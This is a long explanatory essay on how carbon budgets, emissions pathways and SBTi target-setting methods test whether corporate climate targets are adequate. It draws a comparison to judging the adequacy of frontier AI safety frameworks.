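# How carbon budgets test whether a corporate climate target is sufficient, and what could do the same for AI safety commitments

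## What is the difference between meeting a target and having a sufficient one?

A corporate climate target is a company's public commitment to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount by a stated year. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Both began as voluntary commitments that companies draft themselves, so a company can write one that requires very little of it. AI policy has no settled way for outsiders to detect such weak commitments, but climate researchers and standard-setters have built one for climate targets over the past decade. It starts from the total carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can still emit and derives a minimum target for each company.

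In one hypothetical case, a packaging manufacturer promises in 2020 to cut its emissions by 5% by 2030. It replaces some old boilers, and in 2030 its emissions are 5% lower. In another, an AI developer's safety policy requires only that somebody write an internal memo about the risks before the company releases a model that its staff think risky. The staff write the memo, file it and release the model.

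An auditor with full access to both companies would find that each had done what it promised, but would still not know whether 5% was enough or whether the model was safe to release.

### Conformity and adequacy

Both companies show conformity, which means doing what one's own target or policy says. Neither has shown adequacy, which means that the target or policy, if kept, would be enough to avoid the harm it addresses. Researchers who study AI safety policies make the same distinction in different terms. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) grades a framework's "effectiveness" (whether following it would keep risk acceptable) separately from "adherence" (whether the company will follow it). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy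 reviews and gives practical guidance only on compliance reviews.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that checking a company's claims achieves little if the claims are trivial. Their example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system", is close to the invented memo. They therefore want auditors to assess companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

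Judging companies only by whether they meet their targets can rank those that cut emissions less above those that cut more. Suppose a second manufacturer of the same size promises a 50% cut and achieves 30%. It has broken its promise but cut six times as much as the first, which promised 5%. Ranking companies by kept promises would put it below the first, and other companies would learn to promise less.

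Doing what the best companies do does not make a commitment adequate either. Alaga and colleagues allow that current best practice may fall short across the whole industry, and that an ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety.

Countries could meet all their climate pledges and still miss the goal those pledges are meant to serve. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each government writes its own pledge. The treaty's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, with efforts to stay below 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if governments carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. The difference of 0.3–0.5°C arises because governments have not yet adopted the policies that their pledges require. The rest of the distance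 to the goal would remain even if every government met its pledge, because the pledges themselves fall short. Comparing projections from year to year also shows how little new pledges add. The projection for full implementation was 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier, but changes of method account for 0.1°C of the improvement, and the US withdrawal from the treaty cancels another 0.1°C.

### The five parts of an outside yardstick

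Anyone can do that subtraction for countries, because there is a temperature goal that no single government set and a method for converting emissions into degrees of warming. An external adequacy benchmark would allow the same for companies. It is a standard, not set by the company, that others can use to judge whether the company's target is sufficient, and it needs five parts.

| Part | What it has to supply | Fact or value judgement? |
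|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Something outsiders can count, in the same unit at every company | Fact, given an agreed convention for what counts as whose |
| A known link to harm | A relation that converts the quantity into expected damage | Fact, with scientific uncertainty |
| An outside limit | A ceiling on the quantity, set by someone other than the company | Value judgement about how much harm, at what odds, is tolerable |
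| An allocation rule | A formula that divides the total among companies | Value judgement about who should carry the burden |
| A validator able to say no | A body that compares a company's target with its share and can reject it | Fact when the body applies the rule; its powers and independence are a choice |

In climate policy the quantity is tonnes of greenhouse gas. Deciding which company a tonne belongs to is harder, and the usual convention comes from the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from making the materials it buys to its customers' use of what it sells.

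The same tonne of emissions can appear in several companies' accounts. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example in which a power generator's scope 1 emissions are also the scope 2 emissions of someone running an electrical appliance, and the scope 3 emissions of both the appliance's manufacturer and its retailer. Adding up scope 3 across companies therefore overstates the total. But leaving scope 3 out can omit a company's largest source of emissions, according to the GHG Protocol's scope 3 standard. The meaning of the packaging manufacturer's 5% depends on whether it covers only the boilers or also the plastic that the company buys.

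Tonnes of CO2 are worth counting because they are linked to harm. CO2 keeps warming the planet for centuries, so temperature depends on the total that people have emitted since industrialisation began, regardless of when they emitted it. Scientists can therefore estimate a remaining carbon budget for any warming limit, which is the net CO2 that the world can still emit with a given probability of staying below that limit. The legal scholar Nadav Orian Peer calculates in *Corporate Climate Targets* (2025) that the budget remaining for 1.5°C in 2020 would last a little over a decade at the current rate of emissions. To stay within any fixed budget, the world must eventually reach net zero, where removals of CO2 from the atmosphere balance the remaining emissions.

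The budget figures come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 member countries that the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports, which assess the published literature; the panel does no research of its own. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they may project the consequences of different emissions scenarios but leave the choice of action to governments. Governments set the external limit when they agreed on the Paris temperature goal.

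A global budget alone doesn't determine how much any single company must cut. One manufacturer's emissions are far too small to decide whether the world passes 1.5°C, so the manufacturer can always argue that its own cuts make no difference. An allocation rule answers that argument by assigning the company a share. The simplest rule requires every emitter to cut at the global rate, and a common version of the global goal is a cut of about half between 2020 and 2030, then net zero by 2050. Under that rule, the packaging manufacturer's 5% is about a tenth of the required cut, so its target is insufficient whether or not the company meets it.

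The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is the most influential body that judges whether corporate climate targets are sufficient. It is a charity that writes standards for these targets, and its subsidiary validates them. SBTi's *About us* page lists five founders: the conservation group WWF, the World Resources Institute, the environmental disclosure organisation CDP, the We Mean Business Coalition and the UN Global Compact. Companies take part voluntarily. The initiative began in 2015, and the number of companies with validated targets grew from about 4,200 in 2023 to 10,000 in January 2026, as ESG Today reported in *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*. Those 10,000 made up more than 40% of the value of the world's listed companies, according to SBTi (2026). By June 2026 the total had passed 11,000.

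The SBTi's procedures now reflect the distinction between adequacy and conformity. The second version of its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026), which takes effect in February 2027, provides for two assessments. In Target Validation, a validation body checks a proposed target against the standard's criteria, including how ambitious the target has to be. In the End-of-cycle Assessment, about five years later, it checks the company's progress. The standard uses "conformity assessment" for any check of a company against a standard, so Target Validation is formally a conformity check too. It is also evidence of adequacy because the company did not write the criteria, though that evidence is only as good as the criteria are. The standard also defines net zero for a company as cutting emissions in all three scopes to zero, or to a small residual level consistent with global or sectoral pathways,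 and neutralising the remainder by durably removing and storing CO2.

A validator can reject a target only on the basis of what it examines. Companies must resolve material failures from earlier assessments before the SBTi approves a new target, which gives the process some force. But neither the SBTi nor its validation bodies verify the emissions data that companies submit; where the standard requires assurance, the company must get it from a third party. Each company must also have a transition plan, but validation covers only whether the plan exists and contains the required elements, not its quality or feasibility. Companies that extract fossil fuels cannot have targets validated until the SBTi finishes its methods for the sector, so the process gives no verdict on most of the industry whose products cause much of the warming.

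### Where the science stops

Orian Peer argues that not every step from the carbon budget to a company's target is a calculation, though the phrase "science-based" can suggest otherwise. Peer compares the process to the founding of a tax system. An expert committee works out how much revenue a new country needs, and nobody disputes the figure. A legislative committee then writes a tax code to raise it, choosing whether to tax income, property or sales, and how steeply. Calling the code "based on" the experts' work would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that legislators decided who pays. In this comparison, the IPCC is the expert committee and the SBTi is the legislature. Peer does not accuse the SBTi of misrepresenting its targets, but objects that people grant its allocation choices a legitimacy that is warranted only for the budget.

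The equal-rate rule, under which everyone cuts emissions by the same percentage, looks neutral but gives the largest shares of the remaining budget to the largest current emitters. Researchers call this grandfathering. The United States, with about 9% of global emissions in 2020, would get about 9% of the remaining budget, even though its emissions per person are about six times India's and its historical contribution is about seven times India's. The Paris Agreement rejects this kind of equal treatment and says that responsibilities should reflect countries' differing capabilities and circumstances. But if India cuts more slowly, someone else has to cut faster to stay within the same total. Scientific analysis can show whether a set of shares adds up to the budget, but not which set is fair.

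Even the budget contains a judgement, because each figure comes with a probability. Requiring a higher chance of staying below 1.5°C leaves less CO2 to emit. The 1.5°C pathway that Orian Peer uses offers a probability of more than 50%, and whether that is high enough depends on how much risk one is willing to tolerate. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* records that some critics go further and contend that the IPCC will inevitably be prescriptive, if only tacitly and unintentionally. They may well be right, but a benchmark can contain value judgements and still be useful, provided that someone other than the company makes them and outsiders can see what they are.

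### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

The AI developers in question are those at the frontier. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best available on a wide range of capability tests. As the best models improve, a model that hasn't changed can therefore drop out of the category.

Frontier safety frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, such as chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Alaga and colleagues define "catastrophic" as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic damage, and concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In a typical framework, they write, the developer identifies how a model could lead to catastrophe, tests models for the relevant capabilities, specifies the safeguards required at each capability level, and sets up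 internal oversight to make sure that staff follow the policy. Only four companies had published such a framework when they wrote in 2024. By May 2025, Homewood and colleagues counted 12, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

These documents are far more substantial than the invented memo policy. They specify practices before the risks materialise, so regulators and the public can examine them in advance, a benefit that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) emphasises. But outsiders have no benchmark to judge them against. Alaga and colleagues observed in 2024 that each developer sets its own risk threshold because there is no universal standard for acceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Some laws now hold developers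 to their own published policies, which makes the commitments harder to break but does not strengthen what they promise.

Brundage and colleagues break the problem into three needs: standards for sufficient safety, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do. Auditors can supply the evidence, but the standards have to come from another source.

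## How does climate science turn a temperature limit into emissions budgets and pathways?

Once climate scientists have estimated the remaining carbon budget for a temperature limit, modellers work out how emissions could fall over the coming decades without exceeding it. The budget depends mostly on physics once someone has chosen the limit and the acceptable odds of exceeding it. The pathways depend much more on assumptions about technology and cost, and the SBTi makes further judgements when it chooses which pathways to use.

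### Why cumulative emissions predict warming

Long-term warming from CO2 rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have emitted. Scientists call the slope of that line the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a median estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2. This annual update applies the IPCC's methods to new data between the panel's main assessments.

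The line is straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the atmosphere traps a little less heat than the one before, which would tend to flatten the line. But as total emissions grow, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

At this slope, the world's current emissions of about 42 Gt a year add nearly 0.02°C of warming annually. A company that emits a million tonnes adds a little under half a millionth of a degree. The long-term temperature is almost the same whether the company emits those tonnes in Ohio or Gujarat.

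A carbon budget is possible only because the timing of CO2 emissions, like their location, matters little to the warming they cause. If warming depended on the current rate of emissions, a temperature limit would imply a limit on that rate instead of a finite total. Methane works more like that because it breaks down in the atmosphere within about a decade, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions. Carbon budgets therefore cover only CO2, and scientists deduct the warming expected from everything else before calculating them.

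### The budget equation

The IPCC's method combines the temperature limit with five estimates:

> Remaining carbon budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future non-CO2 warming − warming after emissions stop) ÷ TCRE − Earth-system feedbacks

For a limit of 1.5°C and a 50% chance of staying below it, the inputs in the 2026 update are as follows.

| Term | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
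| Temperature limit | Warming above the 1850–1900 average that governments want to avoid | 1.5°C |
| Warming so far | Human-caused warming, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Future non-CO2 warming | Further warming from other gases and from the loss of pollution that cools the planet | 0.10°C |
| Warming after emissions stop | Further warming from past CO2 once the world reaches net zero | None subtracted |
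| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2 | 0.45°C |
| Earth-system feedbacks | Effects that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost | 7 Gt |

Subtracting 1.24 and 0.10 from 1.5 leaves 0.16°C of warming for future CO2 to cause. Dividing by 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt gives about 356 Gt. The figure for past warming is a ten-year average, so this budget runs from the middle of the decade. People emitted another 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting that and the 7 Gt for feedbacks leaves about 136 Gt. Forster and colleagues report 130 Gt from the start of 2026, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding.

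At 2025 rates, the world would emit the remaining 130 Gt in a little more than three years, and one of those years is almost over. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 Gt for the year, which would leave less than 90 Gt at its end. Fossil emissions are set to fall by 0.4%, but all the CO2 the world emits still reduces the budget.

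The budget may run out before or after warming reaches 1.5°C. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, so at current rates it would reach 1.5°C around 2030. The two dates can differ because other gases add to or subtract from the warming, and because the effect of past CO2 after emissions stop is uncertain.

The term for non-CO2 warming is positive even though the calculation assumes large cuts in other pollutants. In the underlying scenarios, methane emissions fall by about 50% between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from burning coal and oil, forms particles that reflect sunlight. Cutting these emissions saves lives, but it also removes a cooling effect that has offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

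### How the estimate changes, and how wrong it could be

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC put the budget for 1.5°C from the start of 2020 at 500 Gt for a 50% chance, 400 Gt for a 67% chance and 300 Gt for an 83% chance. The budget for a 50% chance has fallen by about 370 Gt in six years. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of that. Updated modelling of particles that cool the climate lowered the budget by about 100 Gt, a newer set of scenarios by about 10 Gt, and higher recent warming by a few tens more.

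So roughly a third of the fall came from better estimates and new temperature data, and would have happened even if the world had emitted less. This is awkward for anyone using the budget as a benchmark, because a target that looked sufficient in 2021 can turn out to be insufficient even if the company met it and nobody else exceeded their share.

Forster and colleagues also calculate budgets for higher limits and for different chances of staying below them. The figures are in Gt of CO2 from the start of 2026, and the last column shows the budget for a 50% chance divided by 2025 emissions.

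| Limit | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance | Years left at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.6°C | 430 | 320 | 240 | 170 | 8 |
| 1.7°C | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 12 |
| 1.8°C | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 | 16 |
| 2.0°C | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 25 |

The percentages in this table are less reliable than they look, because they reflect uncertainty about only one input, the TCRE. The budget could also be about 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how far the world cuts other pollutants. Past warming is uncertain too, with a likely range of 1.0–1.5°C for 2016–2025. By the arithmetic above, a 0.1°C error would shift the budget by about 220 Gt.

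Either of these is larger than the whole budget for 1.5°C. For 2°C, an error of 200 Gt is less than a fifth of the budget that remains for a 50% chance of staying within the limit. The physical relation is equally good in both cases, but the budget it gives is much less precise, relative to its size, when the limit is close.

When the researchers include more of these uncertainties, some budget estimates for low temperature limits and high odds of staying within them are negative. A negative budget means that the world would pass the limit even if everyone stopped emitting today. Getting back below it would then require removing more CO2 from the atmosphere than people emit. The calculation treats a tonne removed as cancelling the warming from a tonne emitted, which is probably about right for small amounts but less accurate for large ones in some model studies.

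Scientists and governments also count emissions differently. Scientists put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 56.3 Gt of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts other gases into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect), but governments' inventories add up to 45.7 Gt. Most of the gap arises because governments count the extra growth of managed forests in CO2-rich air as a human removal of carbon, while scientists count it as part of the natural sink. Carbon budgets follow the scientists' convention, so subtracting officially reported emissions from a budget overstates how much of it is left.

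### Which inputs are political

The temperature limit and the accepted risk of exceeding it are both value judgements, and they greatly affect the budget. Requiring an 83% rather than a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C cuts the budget from 130 Gt to 30 Gt, or from three years of emissions to less than nine months. Raising the limit to 1.6°C increases the budget to 320 Gt.

The Paris Agreement doesn't define "well below" 2°C or state a probability for either of its limits. One reader could take it to mean an even chance of staying under 1.8°C, which allows 680 Gt, and another an 83% chance of staying under 1.7°C, which allows 300 Gt. Their budgets would differ by more than a factor of two even if they agreed on all the physics and on the text of the treaty.

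The assumed cuts in methane are a less visible choice. They are partly a forecast and partly a decision about how to share the burden of cutting emissions, made before anyone divides the CO2 budget. If farmers and gas producers cut methane by less than the scenarios assume, the CO2 budget shrinks for airlines, steelmakers and everyone else.

### From a budget to a pathway

A carbon budget limits total emissions but not their timing, and paths that reach zero in the same year can have different totals. The IPCC's budget is 500 Gt from the start of 2020. In a simplified example, the world begins at 42 Gt a year and reaches zero in 2050. If emissions fall by half by 2030 and then decline steadily to zero, the total is about 525 Gt, slightly over the budget. A straight-line decline from 2020 to 2050 gives 630 Gt. If emissions stay flat until 2030 and then decline steadily, the total is 840 Gt.

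All three paths reach zero in the same year. The calculation shows that an end date alone is not enough, which is why the usual version of the global goal included halving emissions by 2030 as well as reaching net zero by 2050.

The same calculation now requires much faster cuts. To stay within 130 Gt, emissions falling in a straight line from 2026 would have to reach zero in early 2032. A straight-line decline to zero in 2050 would emit about 500 Gt, which is the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.7°C.

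To examine whether power grids and steelworks could follow a given emissions path, researchers use integrated assessment models, which are computer models that represent energy, the economy, land use and the climate together. In a typical run, the modeller enters assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of technologies, and caps total emissions. The model then searches for the cheapest combination of investments and fuel changes that stays within the cap. The result is a scenario, a detailed account of how much coal, wind power or forest each region would have in each decade, and how much it would emit. Other models simulate the effects of policies the modeller specifies, without looking for the cheapest option.

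The IPCC's latest assessment drew on a database of 1,202 such scenarios. Its most ambitious category, C1, contains the 97 that limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or low overshoot". According to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Cross-Sector Pathway Documentation* (2025), these scenarios have at least a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but up to a 67% chance of reaching or passing that level at some point this century. "Low overshoot" allows median warming to exceed the limit by up to about 0.12°C.

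The median scenario in C1, the IPCC's strictest category, has only a 38% chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout the century. (The SBTi document applies that number to the year 2100, but this would contradict the category's definition, so it must refer to the century as a whole.) At least half of C1 scenarios are therefore more likely than not to pass 1.5°C before coming back down.

The odds were slightly better in the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, where the equivalent category had 53 scenarios with a median chance of 46%. The median year of net-zero CO2 has also moved back since then, from about 2051 to about 2055. Both changes happened mainly because scientists revised their estimates of past emissions upwards. A company that aligns itself with "1.5°C with no or low overshoot" is therefore accepting somewhat more risk than the same label implied in 2018.

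### How the SBTi filters the scenarios

Two C1 scenarios can end at the same temperature but imply different emissions cuts for companies this decade. One might cut fossil fuel use quickly, while another might allow more burning now and rely on removing the CO2 later. Removal methods include planting forests and bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means burning crops for energy and storing the resulting CO2 underground. If the removal never happens, the second scenario will have allowed companies to emit far too much, and this will become clear only after it is too late to follow the first.

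The SBTi therefore sets upper limits on such options and discards scenarios that exceed them. The November 2025 draft of the pathways appendix to its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2025) lists the limits and how many of the 97 C1 scenarios meet each one.

| Filter | Limit | C1 scenarios that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from biomass, any year to 2050 | 100 exajoules | 30 |
| CO2 removed by BECCS, any year to 2050 | 3 Gt | 35 |
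| CO2 removed by new forests in 2050 | 3.6 Gt | 80 |
| CO2 stored underground, total for 2010–2050 | 214 Gt | 83 |
| CO2 removed by novel technologies in 2020 | 2.3 million tonnes | 92 |
| Net CO2 uptake by land, total for 2020–2050 | About 99.5 Gt | 95 |
| All of the above | | 19 |

The two limits on bioenergy account for most of the exclusions. The energy limit alone, roughly a sixth of the energy that the world uses today, rules out 67 of the 97 scenarios. It is meant to protect food production, livelihoods and biodiversity, since energy crops compete with farms and wild land. That concern is reasonable, and the SBTi cites published research for the threshold, but it is about the side effects of climate policy. A scenario that exceeds the limit may still keep warming to 1.5°C. The SBTi describes its original pathway as a combination of science and "principled judgments", which seems right.

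The filter for novel removal technologies, such as machines that capture CO2 from the air, excludes only scenarios that exaggerate how much of this removal existed in 2020. It places no cap on later growth. The cross-sector pathway that the SBTi published in March 2025 stays within the budget only if novel methods remove 8–34 Gt in total by 2050. Even the low end requires an average annual rate over 30 years of more than 100 times the 2020 rate. Outside the forestry and farming sectors, the SBTi's criteria at that time did not let companies count removals towards their targets. So the pathway relied on removals that most companies' targets did not require.

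The SBTi added one scenario from outside the IPCC's database to the 19 that survived, the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA first published it in 2021 and has updated it since. The IEA worked backwards from three goals: net-zero CO2 from energy and industry in 2050, access to modern energy for everyone by 2030, and a sharp fall in air pollution. The scenario relies on efficient equipment, more recycling and changes in behaviour, such as different ways of travelling and moving freight. Its emissions for 2020–2050 total about 500 Gt of CO2, which gives a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100.

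On most key measures the IEA scenario lies near the median of the filtered set, although it has less fossil fuel than most. The SBTi prefers it for many purposes because it is more detailed. For instance, it separates a cement plant's emissions into those from making clinker (the main ingredient of cement), burning fuel and using electricity, so that a standard can set specific criteria for each. But the scenario is a single path with no range of uncertainty, and it doesn't model land use.

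In March 2025, the SBTi took the median of all 20 scenarios as a single pathway for most of the economy. The draft methods and pathways for SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), released for comment in June, start from the same 97 C1 scenarios and a newer edition of the IEA's scenario, but list one more filter, which requires fossil fuel use to keep declining after 2050. Eight scenarios remain, seven from the IPCC's database and one from the IEA.

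| | March 2025 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios behind the cross-sector pathway | 20 | 8 |
| Cut in greenhouse gases from energy and industry, 2020–2030 | 45% | 41% |
| Cut in greenhouse gases from energy and industry, 2020–2050 | 89% | 83% |

The stricter filter produced gentler cuts, the opposite of what one might expect. The drafts may differ in other ways, since the March version also adjusted its scenarios to match actual emissions in 2022. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of which model runs to include can move a company's minimum target by several percentage points, even when the temperature goal stays the same.

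The median also comes from only eight scenarios. Four of the seven IPCC scenarios come from different versions of one model, REMIND, and two others come from another, C-ROADS. The IEA's scenario has no regional breakdown, so the separate pathways for richer and poorer countries depend on the seven IPCC scenarios alone. The median is a sensible compromise between a few research teams' assumptions, but the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so it would be a mistake to read it as the most likely or the best route to 1.5°C.

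The new cross-sector pathway applies mainly to scope 3 emissions. For electricity, the June draft uses only the IEA scenario, and the basic method for a company's own emissions uses a straight line to zero instead of a pathway. These choices may change, as SBTi promised in June to publish final methods and pathways in the last quarter of the year (*The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*, 2026).

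### What the models leave out

Many of the scenarios behind these pathways began their modelled cuts around 2020. In the June 2026 draft, greenhouse gas emissions from energy and industry fall by 22% between 2020 and 2025, but actual CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry were still rising in 2025. The draft's scenarios also include about 500 Gt of CO2 emissions from 2020 to 2050, which was the IPCC's budget in 2021. The world emitted 250 Gt in 2020–2025, and Forster and colleagues now estimate that 130 Gt is left, which makes the budget from 2020 only 380 Gt.

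The cross-sector pathway leaves out farming, forestry and other land use because models account for land emissions and removals inconsistently. The SBTi has separate guidance for companies in those sectors. Integrated assessment models, which were built to study whole economies, also simplify the sectors they cover. The SBTi acknowledges that they may lack the detail by region, period and activity needed to set a target for a particular kind of company. Even the IEA scenario groups food processing, textiles, machinery and construction as "light industries".

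The most important omission is equity. The SBTi states that neither the integrated assessment models nor the IEA's model explicitly includes it, and that the results may therefore not reflect historical emissions or principles of burden-sharing. A model that minimizes total cost will close coal plants wherever closing them is cheapest, regardless of whether the country is rich or caused much of the warming so far. Wealthier countries could pay for cuts made elsewhere, but a scenario that shows where emissions fall does not determine who should pay.

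The June 2026 pathways differ by region. Emissions from energy and industry fall by 53% between 2020 and 2030 in advanced economies and by 37% in emerging and developing ones, and by 89% and 81% respectively by 2050. The draft attributes the difference to where each group starts and how its economy is developing, though in practice it may work as a concession to poorer countries. Nobody decided what a fair difference would be and built it into the models, so a company in India that thinks 37% is too much, or one in the United States that thinks 53% is, won't find a fairness argument for either figure in the scenarios.

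## How does a validator turn a global pathway into a test for one company?

A pathway for the steel industry shows how much CO2 steelmakers could emit per tonne of steel in 2030, on average, while staying on course for a climate goal. It does not show what any one steelmaker should do, because a company may start with dirtier plants than its competitors or expect to grow faster. A validator therefore uses a target-setting method, a formula that combines the pathway with a few figures about the company, to calculate the weakest target the company may set.

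The SBTi's June 2026 draft specifies five methods. SBTi's page *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* does not yet list a final version among its resources.

| Method | What the company supplies | What the pathway supplies | What the minimum target limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Decarbonization Approach | Emissions and output now, forecast output | The sector's emissions per unit and its output, now and later | Emissions per unit of output |
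| Linear contraction | Emissions now, net-zero year | Emissions still allowed at net zero, if any | Total emissions |
| Asset decarbonization plan | A list of plants and equipment, with emissions and closing dates | A carbon budget, or deadlines for closing plants | Total emissions |
| Linear alignment | Share of electricity that is low-carbon now | The share needed at net zero | Share of low-carbon electricity |
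| Index alignment | Share of, for example, suppliers on a net-zero course now | The share needed in the target year | The same share |

Companies can use the first three for scope 1, the emissions from their own boilers, furnaces and vehicles.

### The Sectoral Decarbonization Approach

*Aligning corporate greenhouse-gas emissions targets with climate goals* (Krabbe, Linthorst and colleagues, 2015) proposed the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach (SDA) because companies had no clear way to set targets that would keep their combined emissions within a carbon budget. The SDA uses emissions intensity, which is emissions per unit of output, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. Companies in a sector start at different intensities, but all must reach the same very low level by the net-zero year. The sector's pathway determines how fast they move towards it.

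The calculation has four steps:

> d = CI_base − SI_netzero
>
> P = (SI_y − SI_netzero) ÷ (SI_base − SI_netzero)
>
> m = (CA_base ÷ SA_base) ÷ (CA_y ÷ SA_y), but never more than 1
>
> Minimum target intensity = d × P × m + SI_netzero

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CI_base | The company's emissions intensity in the base year, from which the target starts |
| SI_base, SI_y, SI_netzero | The sector's intensity on the pathway in the base year, the target year and the net-zero year |
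| CA_base, CA_y | The company's output in the base year and its forecast output in the target year |
| SA_base, SA_y | The sector's output in the same two years |
| d | The gap between the company today and the sector's net-zero level |
| P | The fraction of the sector's own gap that remains in the target year, which falls from 1 to 0 |
| m | The company's old market share divided by its new one, so it falls as the company gains share |

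A hypothetical steelmaker emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel in 2025. The sector average is 1.8, and the pathway lowers that average to 1.3 in 2030 and 0.1 at net zero. The company expects to produce 20% more steel in 2030, while the sector produces 10% more.

- The gap d is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9.
- The index P is (1.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1.8 − 0.1) = 0.706, so about 71% of the sector's gap remains in 2030.
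- The market share term m is 1.10 ÷ 1.20 = 0.917.
- The minimum target is 1.9 × 0.706 × 0.917 + 0.1, or about 1.33 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel.

If the steelmaker pledges 1.6, the validator should reject the target because it would be insufficient even if the company met it. The pledge would cut intensity by 20%, but the company also plans to make 20% more steel. If it produced a million tonnes of steel in 2025, its total emissions would fall only from 2.0 to 1.92 million tonnes. At an intensity of 1.33, they would fall to 1.60 million.

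The market share term makes the companies' allowances add up to the sector's total under the pathway. Suppose the sector has only one other steelmaker, which also produces a million tonnes, starts at an intensity of 1.6 and does not grow. Without the upper limit on m, the formula would allow the two companies 1.60 and 1.26 million tonnes of CO2 in 2030. The total, 2.86 million, is what the pathway allows for 2.2 million tonnes of steel at 1.3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne.

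The limit on m makes the test slightly stricter than the pathway. A higher m means a weaker target, and the second company's m would be 1.1 because it is losing market share. The SBTi sets it to 1 so that companies growing more slowly than their sector don't get weaker targets. This lowers the second company's allowance to 1.16 million tonnes and puts the total about 4% below the pathway.

The method is weaker in relying on the company's own growth forecast. If the first steelmaker had forecast growth of 10% instead of 20%, its minimum target would have been 1.44. It could then have grown by 20%, emitted 1.73 million tonnes of CO2 and still met the target, because the draft compares only achieved intensity with promised intensity. That is 8% more CO2 than an accurate forecast would have allowed. The limit on m also restricts this problem, since a company gains nothing by forecasting growth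 below the sector's.

For goods a company buys, such as steel for a carmaker, the SBTi drops the market share term, so the minimum depends only on the starting intensity and the pathway.

The numbers in the SBTi's own cement example don't match the formula. The example has a gap of 0.667, an index of 0.813, a market share term of 1.00 and a net-zero level of 0.033. Those figures give a minimum of 0.575 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, an 18% cut from the starting level of 0.7, but the draft gives 0.613 and a cut of 12.5%. An index of about 0.87 would produce that result, so either the index or the answer is probably a misprint.

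### Linear contraction

Many companies, such as a consultancy or a packaging manufacturer with thousands of different products, have no meaningful unit of output. For general manufacturing, services and other operations, the SBTi uses linear contraction, a straight-line reduction from current emissions to the net-zero level.

> Annual cut = (base-year emissions − emissions allowed at net zero) ÷ years until net zero
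>
> Minimum target = base-year emissions − annual cut × years in the target period

A company with several activities calculates a line for each and adds up the results. The SBTi's example is a company that makes cement and machinery. (The draft's summary table steers cement makers towards the other two scope 1 methods, so the example is best read as arithmetic.)

| | Cement | Machinery | Whole company |
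|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2025 | 80 t | 20 t | 100 t |
| Emissions allowed at net zero | 5 t in 2050 | 0 t in 2040 | |
| Annual cut | 3 t | 1.33 t | 4.33 t |
| Emissions in 2030 | 65 t | 13.3 t | 78.3 t |

The minimum target is therefore a cut of 21.7% by 2030. The draft prints 26.6%, because it subtracts 15 from 80 and gets 60.

The packaging manufacturer from the first section, which promised a 5% cut over ten years, would fall far short of the minimum. If it has no net-zero target of its own, the method assumes it reaches zero in 2050. From a 2025 base year, that means cutting 4% of its base-year emissions every year, or 20% by 2030. Even if it promised the 5% cut in five years, that would be only a quarter of the minimum.

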